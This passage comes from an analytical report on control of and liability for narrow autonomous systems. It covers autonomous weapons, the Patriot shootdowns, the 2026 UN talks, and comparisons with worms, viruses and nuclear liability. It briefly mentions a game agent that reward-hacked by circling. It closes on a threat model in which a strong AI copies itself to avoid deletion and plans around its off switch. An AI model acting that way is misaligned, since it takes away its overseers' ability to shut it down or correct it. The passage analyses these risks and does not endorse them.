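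Sparrow adds to Matthias's argument the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, which turns the responsibility gap into a reason for not using the weapon at all. This premise is open to doubt, because bombs have long killed people through malfunctions that were no one's fault, such as a jammed fin, and few people think that one such death makes a whole war unjust.

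The list of candidates may also be too short, because it leaves out the officials who tested and approved the aircraft and the state that sent it. The argument also does not apply to every weapon that meets the Geneva definition. A Harpy flies towards a particular kind of radio signal, so it is much closer to the artillery shell than to Sparrow's aircraft, which weighs the burden of guarding prisoners.

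### Answering for the decision to deploy

The main reply to Sparrow is that the commander is responsible for her decision to use an unpredictable weapon, even if she could not predict what it would do. Suppose she knows that a munition sometimes misidentifies tractors as armoured vehicles, and she launches it over farmland during the harvest. She does not know which farmer it will kill, if any, but she knows the kind of harm she is risking, and she could have waited or used something else. A driver with epilepsy is responsible for a crash during a seizure for the same reason.

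The laws of war contain a similar idea. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. An officer who has no idea what her weapon will attack therefore has a reason not to launch it, and her ignorance does not excuse her if she does.

Sparrow could answer that this makes her responsible only for taking a risk, not for the massacre itself. But people do not accept that excuse from a drunk driver who kills someone.

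The reply is weaker if she had no fair chance to know the risk. If the manufacturer hid test results, or her superiors told her that the weapon never mistakes tractors for targets, they are to blame instead. An army can also give an officer a weapon, order her to use it and leave her to take the blame, which would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Convicting a commander is also difficult because criminal law often requires more than carelessness. The International Criminal Court generally convicts people only for what they did with intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians, but other courts do not have to follow it. A commander might be morally responsible for the farmer's death and still not be guilty of a war crime. Her state would be legally responsible if its forces broke the laws of war, but bereaved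 families rarely have a practical way to get compensation from it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Requiring a person to approve each strike may solve less of this than it seems to, as the loss of two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests. Both were shot down by Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. Depending on its mode, Patriot either recommends an attack to its crew or carries one out unless someone stops it.

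In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and fired. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died.

The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry in May 2004. The battery's software contained a broad description of anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's path matched it as the jet descended to land. The investigators thought the description should have been much narrower, to fit the weapons Iraq actually had. The Tornado also did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of a power failure that the crew had not noticed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers knew little about what else was in the air.

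These soldiers believed that a missile was flying at them and had about a minute to decide. They had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command found that the system had mistaken his jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and that it fired after an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently as a precaution.

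The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. The board estimated that some 60 batteries, operating for a month, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system misclassified an aircraft as a missile once in every million observations, three million observations would produce three such errors. The board recommended giving crews more control, which would require new displays, software and training.

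The soldiers in the Tornado case were in the loop and could have refused to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the object came from the system whose judgement they were supposed to check. Even a sceptical crew would have had little information to weigh against the label on the screen, so the problem went beyond automation bias. Their approval would have been a better check with a working link to headquarters and a narrower description of the threat.

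### Escalation between automated forces

A single mistaken shot can also start a fight. Suppose two navies keep armed, uncrewed boats in a disputed strait. Each navy has programmed its boats to return fire and to treat a targeting radar pointed at them as the start of an attack. One boat misidentifies a fishing vessel as a threat and turns on its targeting radar. An opposing boat detects the signal and fires. Others nearby return fire, and within 20 seconds a dozen boats are burning. Every boat has acted as programmed, but the two admirals now have to decide whether the other side meant to attack, and neither has much reason to believe a denial.

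Writers on the subject use the term "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, for a conflict in which opposing autonomous weapons react to each other faster than people can follow, as rival trading programs did in the crash. Nobody can test beforehand how two navies' systems will interact, because neither navy will share its software with an enemy. War may be more dangerous than trading, because the exchange in Chicago could stop trading for everyone at once, while no authority can stop both navies.

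The comparison is poor in other respects. Trading programs deal with each other all day, whereas opposing forces mostly keep apart. A navy can also set its boats to hold fire and accept that it may lose some. Losing a machine may provoke people less than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

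No publicly documented battle has escalated because two autonomous forces reacted to each other. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game set in a future crisis in East Asia, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But it was one game, and its result depended on what people thought such machines would do. Such escalation is plausible enough for navies to take precautions, such as keeping automated boats far apart, but nobody can say how likely it is.

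### Tracking and tracing

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted to exclude arrangements in which a person merely presses a button whenever a light comes on. The best-known attempt to define the phrase is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that she accepts as her own.

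Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If there is a good reason not to attack, the attack should not happen. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

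A system can meet both conditions without a person approving each strike, and such approval is not enough to meet them. The Patriot soldiers pressed the button, but the system failed the tracking condition because nothing in it responded to an excellent reason not to fire. "System" here includes the people, their orders and their training as well as the machine, so the machine itself does not have to understand moral reasons.

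### Applying the conditions to one munition

Suppose an officer wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. Her loitering munition attacks only one model of radar, within an area ten kilometres by ten kilometres, and crashes harmlessly into a field if it finds nothing within two hours. She watched video of the area that morning, which is empty farmland.

The munition responds directly to one relevant reason, namely that the object is a military radar. It cannot detect civilians standing beside the radar, but the officer has checked for them, and because the search is short, her check is still fairly reliable when the munition strikes. The munition also can't recognise a white flag, but a crew that wants to surrender can switch off its radar, which leaves the munition with nothing to home in on. The arrangement as a whole therefore tracks the most important reasons reasonably well, even though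 the munition itself detects only the radar.

Suppose she enlarges the square to 40 by 40 kilometres and extends the search to 12 hours. The area is now 16 times as large and the search six times as long, so if civilians come close to such radars at random and at a steady rate, the number of dangerous moments rises 96-fold. The morning's video no longer helps much, because it shows a small part of the area and may be half a day old.

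The choice of target matters just as much. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. (The CCW is the UN convention under which the experts meet.) A radar for guiding missiles will still be military after two hours, but a bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them, and they may have got off by the time the munition finds it.

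Tracing requires the officer to know what the munition can do, including what it tends to mistake for a radar. She won't know this if she received it yesterday with only a leaflet. A colonel at headquarters may know the munition well but not the farmland. Between them they have the knowledge, but no single person understands what this launch is likely to do. This is a small-scale version of the problem of many hands, and the army could solve it by training the officer.

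| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, 100 square kilometres, two hours, trained officer | Largely met | Met |
| The same, but 1,600 square kilometres and 12 hours | Poor, because the officer's check covers too little and goes out of date | Met, and she is to blame for launching |
| The same as the first, but the target is any bus | Poor, because the munition cannot tell who is inside | Met, and she is to blame for launching |
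| The same as the first, but an untrained officer | Largely met, if somebody else chose suitable limits | Doubtful |

### Is the idea too vague or too demanding?

Many governments and lawyers complain, with some justification, that nobody knows how much control is "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes delegates arguing over a rival phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, October 2025) still lists how to ensure human control among the main disagreements.

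A defender can reply that the law uses many imprecise terms. Courts apply "reasonable care" every day, although no definition of it settles every road accident in advance. Armies can also set specific requirements for control, such as limits on area and time. The experts' draft of July 2026 partly did this. According to the ICRC, it prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also listed specific measures for human judgement and control, and required a weapon's workings to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ban on unforeseeable effects partly covers the tracking condition. Traceability requires less than the tracing condition, however, because a perfect record of what a weapon did may lead to an officer who never understood it.

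States can also agree on words without agreeing on what they require. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read "control" and "human judgment" as new legal standards, or as a demand for constant direct control at every phase. The comparison with reasonable care is weakest here because courts have given that phrase a fairly settled meaning over many years, whereas states would mostly judge their own weapons, often in secret.

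Another objection is that the standard would rule out weapons that almost everyone accepts. In the Second World War, bomber crews often had little idea where their bombs would land. Today some warships have automatic guns that shoot at incoming missiles, because a sailor who had to approve each shot might be too late. One can accept that the standard rules out the bombing, since much of it would be unlawful now. The ship's gun probably meets the standard, because it defends a small area at sea against objects flying at the ship at great speed, and there are few reasons not to shoot at such an object. But the object might be a friendly aircraft, as in the Patriot cases, so the crew still has to know when to switch the gun off.

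Deciding whose reasons a weapon should track is harder. A munition that responded perfectly to the wishes of an officer planning a massacre would be under her control in the ordinary sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify relevant moral reasons, which excludes hers, but people at war disagree about which reasons are moral. The laws of war are the obvious common standard, but even full compliance with them would not satisfy people who believe that no machine should ever choose whom to kill.

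The ICRC comes close to that view for weapons aimed at people. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Tracking supports this proposal because a soldier, unlike a tank whose crew gives up, stops being a lawful target at the moment of surrender, and the weapon would have to detect this change.

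### The American directive

The United States has had rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

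The directive works mainly through testing and review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Patriot cases suggest that realistic testing is very valuable. But a department can change or waive its own directive, and other countries cannot check how it applies the word "appropriate".

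### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented case of partly autonomous targeting. Both sides jam radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with his drone just before it hits. Many drones therefore carry software for the last stretch. The pilot picks a vehicle on his screen, and the drone tracks it and steers towards it without him. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than one and a half drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

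In these attacks a person still chooses the target. The operator can't call off the strike during the last stretch, but neither can someone who has fired a shell. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* adds that operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly themselves, while people continue to decide on strikes.

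It is less certain whether any drones have chosen their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had done so in small-scale attacks, but this is a manufacturer's claim about its own product. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used, but only in a few instances. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use.

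Outsiders can rarely tell whether a pilot or the software chose a drone's target, because video of the strike looks the same either way. An army can also use a software update to give a drone the ability to choose targets. This helps to explain why the experts in Geneva defined autonomous weapons by capability. A drone that can find its own targets falls under their definition even when a pilot picks them. But inspectors would need access to the software to find out what a drone can do.

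### The talks in Geneva

The experts' group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours on changes to the wording and had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike. Such checks can be nominal, as in the Tornado case, but without the requirement an army does not have to make them at all.

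The convention's review conference met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with this work. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate" only an "instrument", which would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

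Løvold is not a neutral witness, but the conference's president confirmed part of his account. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

The experts now have two years to develop the instrument. They can also recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

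| State | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Against new binding rules, because the existing laws of war already cover these weapons |
| United States | Against a binding treaty; proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to write |
| Israel | Against a binding treaty |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | For a political agreement without the force of a treaty |
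| France, Germany | Reports conflict |
| China, Iran, Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or were ready to |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | For binding rules as soon as possible |

Russia's argument and the grouping of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey come from the *Guardian*'s reporting, relayed in The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. The same report puts France and Germany in that group, but IBTimes UK, relying on the American broadcaster NPR, lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France and Germany may have changed their positions during the week, or may have wanted a timetable while hoping for a weaker text.

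China's support for a ban probably means less than it seems to. In a 2022 working paper, China defined unacceptable weapons as ones that no person can stop after launch, that kill indiscriminately and that learn to expand their own abilities in ways people do not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a ban that narrow would not cover loitering munitions.

Counts of the treaty's supporters also need careful reading. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The ICRC cites 163 states that voted in October for a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The ICRC describes that resolution as calling for negotiations on an "instrument", which a government can support without wanting a treaty.

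Russia is right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. An officer who launches a munition that cannot tell soldiers from civilians over a village is breaking the law. But the existing rules do not limit the area, time or target type, or specify what an officer must know about the weapon before using it.

States that want such limits could write a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. More than 160 states joined, and many destroyed their stocks. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

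## Comparison with nuclear, biological and other dual-use technologies

A state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty can destroy its mines in front of foreign witnesses, but it cannot prove in the same way that it has deleted a targeting program, because a copy may remain on another computer. Germs and computer worms are just as hard to account for, so whether narrow autonomous systems raise distinctive problems depends partly on which older technology one compares them with.

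The table compares the technologies on five points. "Living agents" are viruses, bacteria and other organisms that people release or fail to contain. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help.

| | Narrow autonomous systems | Nuclear power | Living agents | Computer worms | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what selects the harmful act? | Often the system, within a goal that people set | Nobody, in an accident | A person may choose the release, but nobody chooses each victim | The program, by its author's rules | Usually the crew, sometimes the flight software |
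| Does behaviour change after release? | Through updates, and in a few systems through learning | Only through wear and repairs | Yes, through mutation | Rarely, unless the author sends new code | Only through approved changes |
| Can one tell peaceful from military forms? | Depends on the task | Mostly | Seldom | Seldom | Usually |
| Does a scarce material allow control? | No | Yes | No, with rare exceptions | No | No, but licensing works instead |
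| Who is liable? | Depends on the country and the facts | The plant's operator | Whoever was careless, if anyone can prove it | The author, if the police find him | The airline towards its passengers, the maker for defects |

### Does only AI act by itself?

Scherer holds that autonomy sets AI apart from earlier inventions. One test of this view is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released on 2 November 1988. Morris wanted to show how weak security was on the young internet. His worm used no AI and contained no instruction to destroy anything. It entered a computer through one of several weaknesses, such as an easily guessed password, and then looked for other computers to enter.

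Morris knew that many copies on one computer would slow it down and lead to the worm's discovery, so he made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy. An administrator could have kept the worm out by setting a computer to always answer yes, so Morris had the worm install another copy after every seventh yes. He badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would contact the same computer. A computer that answered yes 70 times received ten extra copies.

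Computers at universities and military sites across the United States slowed down or crashed. People often say the worm hit 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but this was little more than a guess. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

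In 1995 government scientists were testing whether a virus that kills rabbits within days could safely control Australia's wild rabbits, a serious pest. They kept the infected animals in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, off the coast of South Australia. In October the virus turned up on the mainland, probably carried by flies, and soon afterwards it appeared hundreds of kilometres away. It killed millions of rabbits within months. In 1996 the government approved its release nationwide, although it had already reached much of the country.

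Neither loss of control involved AI. Programmers worked out how to stop the worm within days, but nobody has regained control of the virus. The virus case is a general loss of control under Scherer's definition, and a more complete one than any that a trading program or a robotaxi has caused.

The worm entered every computer it could, whereas a loitering munition passes over most of the objects it detects and attacks one. A defender of Scherer could fairly object that neither the worm nor the virus really chose anything. But ordinary software can also make a harmful decision that no person has ordered. MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, yet it lowered the aircraft's nose by itself when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft triggered it repeatedly.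 The pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

A guard dog has all three of the abilities that people call autonomy. It works while its owner sleeps, decides how to stop an intruder and learns which visitors to ignore. Autonomy is therefore not unique to AI, although few earlier machines combined these abilities. Unlike a dog's judgement, a narrow AI system's judgement can be copied, so a company can install the same faulty judgement in 3,000 cars overnight.

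The people in charge of the worm and the virus foresaw the kind of harm each could cause, but misjudged how likely it was or how well their precaution would work. Morris did not expect the damage he caused, but he had foreseen the danger of too many copies, since he built in a check against it. The scientists chose an island because they had foreseen that the virus might escape.

A jury convicted Morris, and in 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. It held that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The courts held him responsible for a program that ran out of his control within hours, so loss of control does not by itself produce a responsibility gap.

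### When a person chooses the harm

People sometimes cite misuse of AI as evidence that autonomous systems are hard to control. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at a small American drug company published the best-known example in 2022. Their software proposes molecules that might become medicines and normally avoids toxic ones, but for a conference on the misuse of science they had it look for toxic molecules instead. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) describes the result as 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. It would be more accurate to call them predictions, since the researchers made none of the molecules.

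The demonstration is alarming, but it does not involve loss of control, because the software optimized for toxicity, the goal a person had chosen. If a poisoner had done the same, he would clearly have been responsible, and no theory of machine learning would have been needed to show it. In the CoastRunners game, by contrast, OpenAI wanted the boat to win races, but it learned to go round in circles instead.

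The same machine can cause harm through misuse or through a fault in its autonomous operation. A man might use a delivery drone to drop a bomb on his neighbour's house, or the drone might drop a parcel on a child because it failed to recognise her. To prevent the bombing, a company might check its customers and restrict what they can attach to the drone. These measures would not protect the child from the parcel. That would take better sensors or a rule against dropping parcels when people are near.

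The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking whether a policy proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI itself as the relevant actor. It is about general-purpose systems, but the question is just as useful for drones.

Even when a user is clearly responsible for harm, the maker may be responsible too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable when inadequate security lets an intruder cause harm. They think AI companies should likewise answer for what others do with their systems. Holding the maker of a drug-discovery program responsible would be fair if it had left the program on an open server, but harsh if a licensed laboratory had lied about its plans.

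Turning a list of molecules into a weapon also takes much more work. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year collecting specialists' views through interviews, a survey and a workshop. They conclude that AI has not yet revolutionised the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, partly because someone still has to obtain the materials, handle them and deliver the weapon. This is expert opinion, and Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that there are few historical cases to check it against. A narrow autonomous system that already controls a car or a missile can cause harm without any such further steps.

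### Change after release

Learning during use looked like a good candidate for a difference in kind when AI systems were compared with fertiliser, and it still does when they are compared with nuclear power. A reactor's pipes corrode and its pumps wear out, but the reactor does not learn new ways of operating from experience.

Once a biological agent is released, both it and its hosts can change in ways nobody designed. In 1950 Australia released the rabbit virus myxoma, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because mosquitoes spread the virus and had more time to pick it up from rabbits that died slowly. The surviving rabbits also passed on some resistance to their young.

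Narrow learning systems and viruses can both change after release, but changes in a learning system are easier to control. The maker of a learning lift chooses the goal towards which it adjusts itself, and an engineer can read its current settings, restore an earlier version or switch the learning off. None of this is possible with a virus that is already in the wild.

Aviation has the strictest approach to change. Manufacturers must get changes to flight software approved, and Kierans and colleagues describe standards that require documentation throughout the software's life. They argue that these rules have helped the industry innovate by making liability more predictable. However, the rules did not catch the fault in MCAS, and correcting a fault under them can be slow. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing revised the program and they reviewed its work. Waymo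 could correct its school-bus fault far more quickly, but the update that introduced the fault had needed no such approval.

### Telling a weapon from a tool

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military use and AI has none. A power station can run on uranium enriched far less than a bomb requires, so the United States can supply reactors and fuel to countries that promise not to enrich uranium themselves. By contrast, they write, an AI system that helps design a medicine could also help design a nerve agent.

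Civilian and military nuclear technology are less separate than some comparisons with AI suggest. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Inspectors can still measure how far the uranium has been enriched. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while bombs generally need about 90%.

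The contrast is also weaker for narrow AI systems, because their potential for military use varies from task to task. A lift controller has no obvious military use, and neither does a program that looks for lung cancer. But software that keeps a moving object in the centre of a picture can make a camera drone follow a cyclist down a mountain or steer an armed drone into a truck, and an inspector who saw only the code could not tell which it was for.

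Biology faced the dual-use problem long before AI did. Developing a vaccine may require growing the germ it protects against. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention therefore defines what it bans largely by purpose, and allows germs in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. A ban that defines autonomous weapons by their purpose would likely face similar problems.

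### Control without a scarce material

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce and hide. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips, because few countries can make the most powerful ones. They agree that once a developer openly releases a model, hardly anything can stop it from spreading.

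This dispute is about the largest general-purpose models. Most narrow systems need far less computing power. The software that guides a drone over its last few hundred metres can run on a small, cheap computer, so limits on the most advanced chips would hardly affect it.

Similarly, living agents are hard to control because a thief with one vial can grow more. Smallpox is an exception because doctors eradicated the disease, and the virus officially remains in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

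Aviation does not depend on a scarce material either, but governments control it well. An airliner is large, needs an airport and cannot legally take off without a registration and a certificate. Robotaxis are similar. They have number plates and drive in public view, and the company that runs them needs a permit. California could therefore bar Waymo's cars from its freeways without controlling chips. A pricing program is more like a computer worm, because it can run on any computer and outsiders may never learn that it exists.

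### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Designers, builders and hundreds of suppliers contribute to a nuclear power station, so an accident there can easily raise the problem of many hands. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), an official commentary on a treaty that most of western Europe has joined, justifies special rules partly on the grounds that several people might have caused the damage and the victims would have great difficulty finding out which of them was legally liable.

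The treaty solves this by making only the plant's operator liable, which lawyers call channelling. Suppose that a valve fails and radiation contaminates a farm. The cause may be a bad design, a contractor's poor fitting or neglect by the operator's staff, but the farmer does not have to find out which. She has to show that the radiation came from the plant and caused her loss, and the operator must pay even if it took every care.

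*The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives two main reasons for channelling liability to the operator. It avoids long lawsuits among companies over who was at fault. It also means that only the operator needs insurance, so insurers can put all their available cover into one policy instead of spreading it over every supplier.

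In return, the law usually limits how much the operator has to pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers of cover under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion would cover only a small part of the damage from a major accident.

The United States reaches much the same result under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the international treaties bar a victim from suing the maker of the valve, whereas the American law allows a court to find the maker liable but requires the operator to pay.

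The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how compensation for nuclear accidents is funded. Each site has $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion altogether, wherever the accident happened. The site's own insurance and a possible 5% surcharge bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The owners pay in yearly instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor, so victims could wait more than six years for the final payment. After a severe release, the owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

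The scheme worked well in its only large test. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, families later returned several thousand dollars they had not needed. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

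Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with three reactors at one site, would be limited to $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether anyone paid for damage above the limit, which is why critics call the limit a subsidy.

### What channelling does about many hands

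Channelling solves the problem of many hands for the victim, who knows from the start whom to claim from. Investigators still have to find out why the valve failed and who was at fault. A supplier that cannot be sued also has less reason to make good valves, though the operator can partly make up for this by inspecting them and writing quality requirements into its contracts.

A 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in England shows what can happen without such a rule. The virus infected cattle near Pirbright, where a research institute and a vaccine company worked with it on neighbouring premises. Investigators concluded that it had probably escaped through leaking drains, but could not prove which of the two it had come from. Farmers who had been unable to sell their healthy animals sued, and in 2009 a court rejected their claims, mainly because their losses were purely financial. Channelling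 alone would not have removed that obstacle, but the revised nuclear treaties also include certain economic losses in the damage for which an operator may have to pay.

Victims of a computer worm may recover little even when it is clear who is responsible. The Morris worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000 to deal with, and the graduate student who released it could not have paid for thousands of sites. Aviation has a milder form of channelling. *The Channelling of Liability under the 1999 Montreal Convention* describes how the treaty directs passengers' claims to the airline, which may then have to recover the money from others.

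Britain's rule for self-driving cars, under which the vehicle's insurer pays first, resembles the airline rule. A legislature that wanted to go further would have to decide to whom to channel liability. The Nuclear Energy Agency says that operators are in the best position to keep their plants safe. For a robotaxi, the party in that position is normally the company that controls the software, which may also run the service. The owner of a private self-driving car is its operator in the everyday sense but cannot correct its software, so liability should go to whoever issues the updates.

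The case for copying the limit on liability is much weaker. The Paris Convention is meant only for exceptional risks and leaves the rest to ordinary law where that law can handle them. A robotaxi crash is usually a road accident of a familiar size, which motor insurers already know how to price. The risk that one bad update could cause many crashes at once is a better argument for a shared fund like the American one.

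### The argument over the nuclear analogy

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying nearly the whole nuclear liability scheme to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. He expects insurers to inspect the developers and press for better safety, as they have done with nuclear plants. He also describes an inspection body that the nuclear industry set up for itself. When one company ignored the body's warnings, the body passed them to the company's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

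Critics say the comparison is misleading. AI Frontiers points out that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. AI Frontiers recommends relying on bodies that already regulate particular fields, such as food and drugs or civil aviation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* says that disagreement over what counts as an "AI incident" could make it difficult to copy nuclear insurance in practice.

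*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some use nuclear history as a warning. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. These points justify studying the analogy, but they give little support to any particular policy taken from it.

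Most of this debate is about general-purpose AI, and the objections change when the system is narrow. Nuclear rules on liability and inspection suit a robotaxi rather well, because it is not a general-purpose technology and the body that should regulate it already exists. The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are a poor fit for narrow systems, because these systems require no material like uranium that inspectors could track, and a drone's targeting software fits on a memory card.

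## Comparison with hypothetical strong AI

Some writers argue that strong AI, unlike a drone's targeting software, would have both the means and a reason to copy itself elsewhere to avoid being deleted. If they are right, strong AI differs in kind from narrow systems, because an off switch that works on a trading program might fail on a system that planned around it.

### Why a strong AI might avoid being switched off

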